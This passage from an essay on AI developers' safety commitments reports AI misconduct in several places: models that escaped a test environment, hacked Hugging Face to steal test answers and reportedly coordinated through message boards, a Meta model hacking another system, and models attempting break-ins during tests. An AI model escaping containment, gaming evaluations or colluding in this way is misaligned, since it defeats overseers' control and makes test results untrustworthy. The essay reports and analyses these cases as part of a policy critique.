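In 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are better than a bare exemption, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are met.

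The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backed away from its own. During this time, Google also added sections to its framework on manipulation and on models that act against their developer's intentions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the reviewers' complaint about "moving the goalposts".

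If every developer has a clause like this, allowing it to relax its safety commitments when another developer does, one careless company can release all the others from their promises. Each of the others can then truthfully say that another company relaxed first.

### OpenAI's halt in August 2026

OpenAI has faced the hardest public test so far of a promise to stop. In July 2026 two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. This was an accident, but OpenAI had chosen to switch off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure what they could do. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the models had worked together through message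 boards.

OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for models that can, for instance, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. At that level, the company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …* (Nolan, 2026), several specialists argued that the models seemed to have reached this level. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, conceded that the wording left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer the question and said it was conducting a review.

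In February, the Midas Project had already accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). In OpenAI's reading, the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that ability. The models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly did work alone for days.

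On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might be Critical. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting new security requirements, and confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

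OpenAI's pause is real evidence that it is willing to keep its safety commitments, because the pause was expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays", and it estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. No rival is known to have done as much. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its own guardrails prevent the behaviour that might call for such a pause, and notes that neither company was stopping altogether.

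It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its exact promise. It halted parts of Astra's development and continued smaller work under stricter controls, while the framework refers to development in general. But the framework only requires OpenAI to specify adequate safeguards before continuing, which it could do fairly quickly. OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has rated Critical, so it never gave that rating to either of the models that hacked Hugging Face. The pause also came after a public disaster and a threatening letter from the states, so a company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same.

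### Has a behaviour problem blocked a launch?

After the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, hallucination and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. Rough measurements or testers' impressions would be enough to block one, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks.

OpenAI kept its promise about tests at least for GPT-5, whose safety report includes sycophancy scores. The August 2026 report on GPT-5.6 has no separate test for sycophancy, though staff may have run one without reporting it.

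There is no public record of OpenAI blocking a launch because of a model's personality, though such a decision might never become public, since companies seldom announce the versions they reject. The closest case is the delay to Astra, when OpenAI wanted stronger evidence about the model's behaviour, specifically that it would stay within the limits set for it. But the danger was hacking, which OpenAI's framework already covered before the company made the new promise.

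The updated GPT-5.6 Sol is a more awkward case. OpenAI released it even though it did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, though not in trials with real users. OpenAI had also trusted user data over a warning from another source in April 2025. The 2026 decision was more defensible, because the trials apparently measured the replies and not how much people liked them, and simulated conversations can exaggerate a problem. Still, a strict reader of OpenAI's promise to block launches would have expected it to hold the model back until it could explain why the results differed. The promise therefore remains unproven, with one piece of evidence against it.

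### How independent experts rate the five developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the broadest comparison. For the July 2026 edition it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, sorted into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, giving each indicator whatever weight they thought right, and the institute averaged their grades. (One of the seven is David Krueger, who objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse.)

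The table shows two of the six areas alongside the kind of incident each developer is best known for. Overall scores run from 0 to 4.3, and the older ones come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Developer | Best-documented product incidents | Current harms | Safety framework | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accidents | B− | B− | 2.67 | 2.66 |
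| OpenAI | Accidents | C | C+ | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Mixed case | C | C | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Policy | D− | C− | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | Policy and mixed cases | F | D | 1.17 | 0.65 |

The grades have serious limits. The experts relied mainly on what companies publish and had to assume official reports were true, so a secretive company and a careless one can look alike. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire and, for the first time, xAI did not. One indicator gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, but a company could have legitimate reasons for refusing to sign. The evidence also predates xAI's new framework and OpenAI's pause.

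### Does the pattern fit?

At first sight, policy incidents seem to go with weaker safety frameworks. The two developers with the clearest policy incidents have the worst grades for their frameworks, and the five companies rank in the same order on current harms, apart from a tie between OpenAI and Google. If the two sets of grades were unrelated, the rankings would match this closely about once in 60 tries.

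But the grades are related, for ordinary reasons. The same panel gives both, and an expert who is appalled by Grok's pictures may read xAI's framework less generously. A company with a large safety staff will also tend to do better on both. The order does not hold among the other companies in the index, either. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta on current harms, although neither has published a safety framework.

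xAI's conduct fits the argument best. It missed its own deadline, launched a major model without a safety report and replaced firm wording with "may". Without xAI, not much is left. Meta had the best-documented policy incident of all, yet it has since improved its framework and overtaken xAI in the ratings. And xAI differs from the rest in so many ways, including its age and the size of its safety team, that its policy incidents may not be what explains its record.

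The kind of incident a company is known for is worst at predicting whether it will keep its pause commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all weakened theirs, whatever kind they were known for. Anthropic's known product failures are ordinary bugs, so if product incidents predicted a general willingness to keep safety commitments, it should have been the last to retreat, but its retreat was the most conspicuous of the four.

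One way to reconcile these findings is that some promises are harder to keep than others. Publishing a report on time takes little effort, so a company that fails to do it probably doesn't care much, and in this small group the company that failed also had policy incidents. Pausing while rivals continue could lose a company its place in the market, and no developer has been willing to promise that without conditions. A clean record in consumer products may show that a developer will keep easy promises, but it seems to be a poor guide to whether it will keep hard ones. This is a guess that fits five cases, and a different guess could easily fit them as well.

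Accidents do little to distinguish the developers, because all of them have had some. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the test. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) mentions similar disclosures from Anthropic and OpenAI. These accidents are more worrying than a flattering chatbot, because keeping a model inside a test environment is one of the skills a developer needs to keep its other promises. They suggest that developers across the industry lack this skill and that better testing would help them all.

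### From chatbots to catastrophes

Safety frameworks deal with disasters, while the policy incidents at Meta and xAI involved flirting, politics and fake pictures. Using those incidents to predict whether safety commitments will hold requires a further argument.

The argument for connecting product decisions to decisions about safety commitments is that in both, a company weighs a safety concern against growth while competitors are close behind. The evidence about a dangerous model may also be as unclear as it was for GPT-4o, which scored well on most tests but made a few experts uneasy. Anthropic has already written that ruling out one of its thresholds required more subjective judgement than it would like. Often the same people make both kinds of decision. Musk and Zuckerberg have the final say over their companies' chatbots and most powerful models. According to the Future of Life Institute's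 reviewers, OpenAI's leadership can overrule the internal group that advises on safety.

However, the teams that write product policy are different from those that handle severe risks. The staff who wrote Meta's rules on romantic chat probably had no part in testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. At xAI, the small safety team was responsible for the most severe risks, and its members may have taken them seriously while colleagues wrote instructions for a jealous AI companion.

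A flirtatious chatbot may earn its developer money, but nobody profits from an epidemic, and executives would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else. This is a good reason to expect developers to take more care to prevent catastrophes, but the incentive is weaker when a disaster seems unlikely. A manager who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand may still be tempted to take that risk for a guaranteed profit this quarter.

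Differences in scrutiny could make safety commitments either more or less likely to hold than product policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about compliance, while no comparable law made Meta follow its chatbot rules. But developers still write the frameworks themselves, so they can comply by promising less. Outsiders are also much less likely to notice when a developer breaks a safety commitment. Anyone on X could see Grok's pictures, but a developer can skip a test on an unreleased model without users knowing.

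A policy incident should therefore count as evidence about whether safety commitments will hold, but as weaker evidence than it is about the developer's next consumer product. In the earlier invented example, one such incident raised the probability that a company puts growth first from 50% to 86%. If an outsider thinks there is an even chance that the same priorities govern the company's most dangerous models, and has no other information, the probability that growth comes first for those models is 68%, halfway between 50% and 86%.

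An accident is better evidence of whether a company's other safeguards will hold when it comes from a faulty process than when it comes from a missing test. A missing test for flattery, for example, reveals little about how well a company can contain a model that hacks. By xAI's own account, retired instructions returned to Grok in July 2025, two months after the company had promised to review such changes. A company that loses track of its chatbot's instructions might also lose track of which safeguards are switched on.

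### When nobody can undo the harm

Most people would rather depend on a well-meaning developer that makes mistakes than on a competent one that doesn't care. This is reasonable for consumer products, because a well-meaning developer learns from its mistakes. The two developers described at the start each have a 46% chance of breaking a commitment at the first launch. If A, which means well, halves its chance of failure every time it fails, and B never changes, A will fail about 1.1 times on average over three launches and B about 1.4 times. The gap widens with every further launch.

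That advantage disappears if the first failure is a catastrophe. A can't learn from a failure it doesn't survive, so the chance of at least one failure in three launches is 84% for both. Where harm is irreversible, a well-meaning but error-prone developer is as dangerous as an indifferent one with the same overall odds of failure. It might be more dangerous if regulators and the public trust it more and check it less.

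The example leaves out near misses, which give a developer a chance to learn before anything irreparable happens. OpenAI tightened its security after one such near miss, the attack on Hugging Face. In tests modelled on the incident, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to 56% of the time. A developer that wants to avoid harm will learn more from a near miss than one that only wants to avoid publicity. But developers benefit only if near misses happen and they stop for long enough to act on them.

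A well-intentioned developer should also allow for its own mistakes. It can leave wider safety margins, invite outsiders to check its work, and wait when it is unsure. If it knows it makes mistakes but rushes ahead anyway because a rival might get there first, its accidents are partly the result of its priorities as well as its limited ability.
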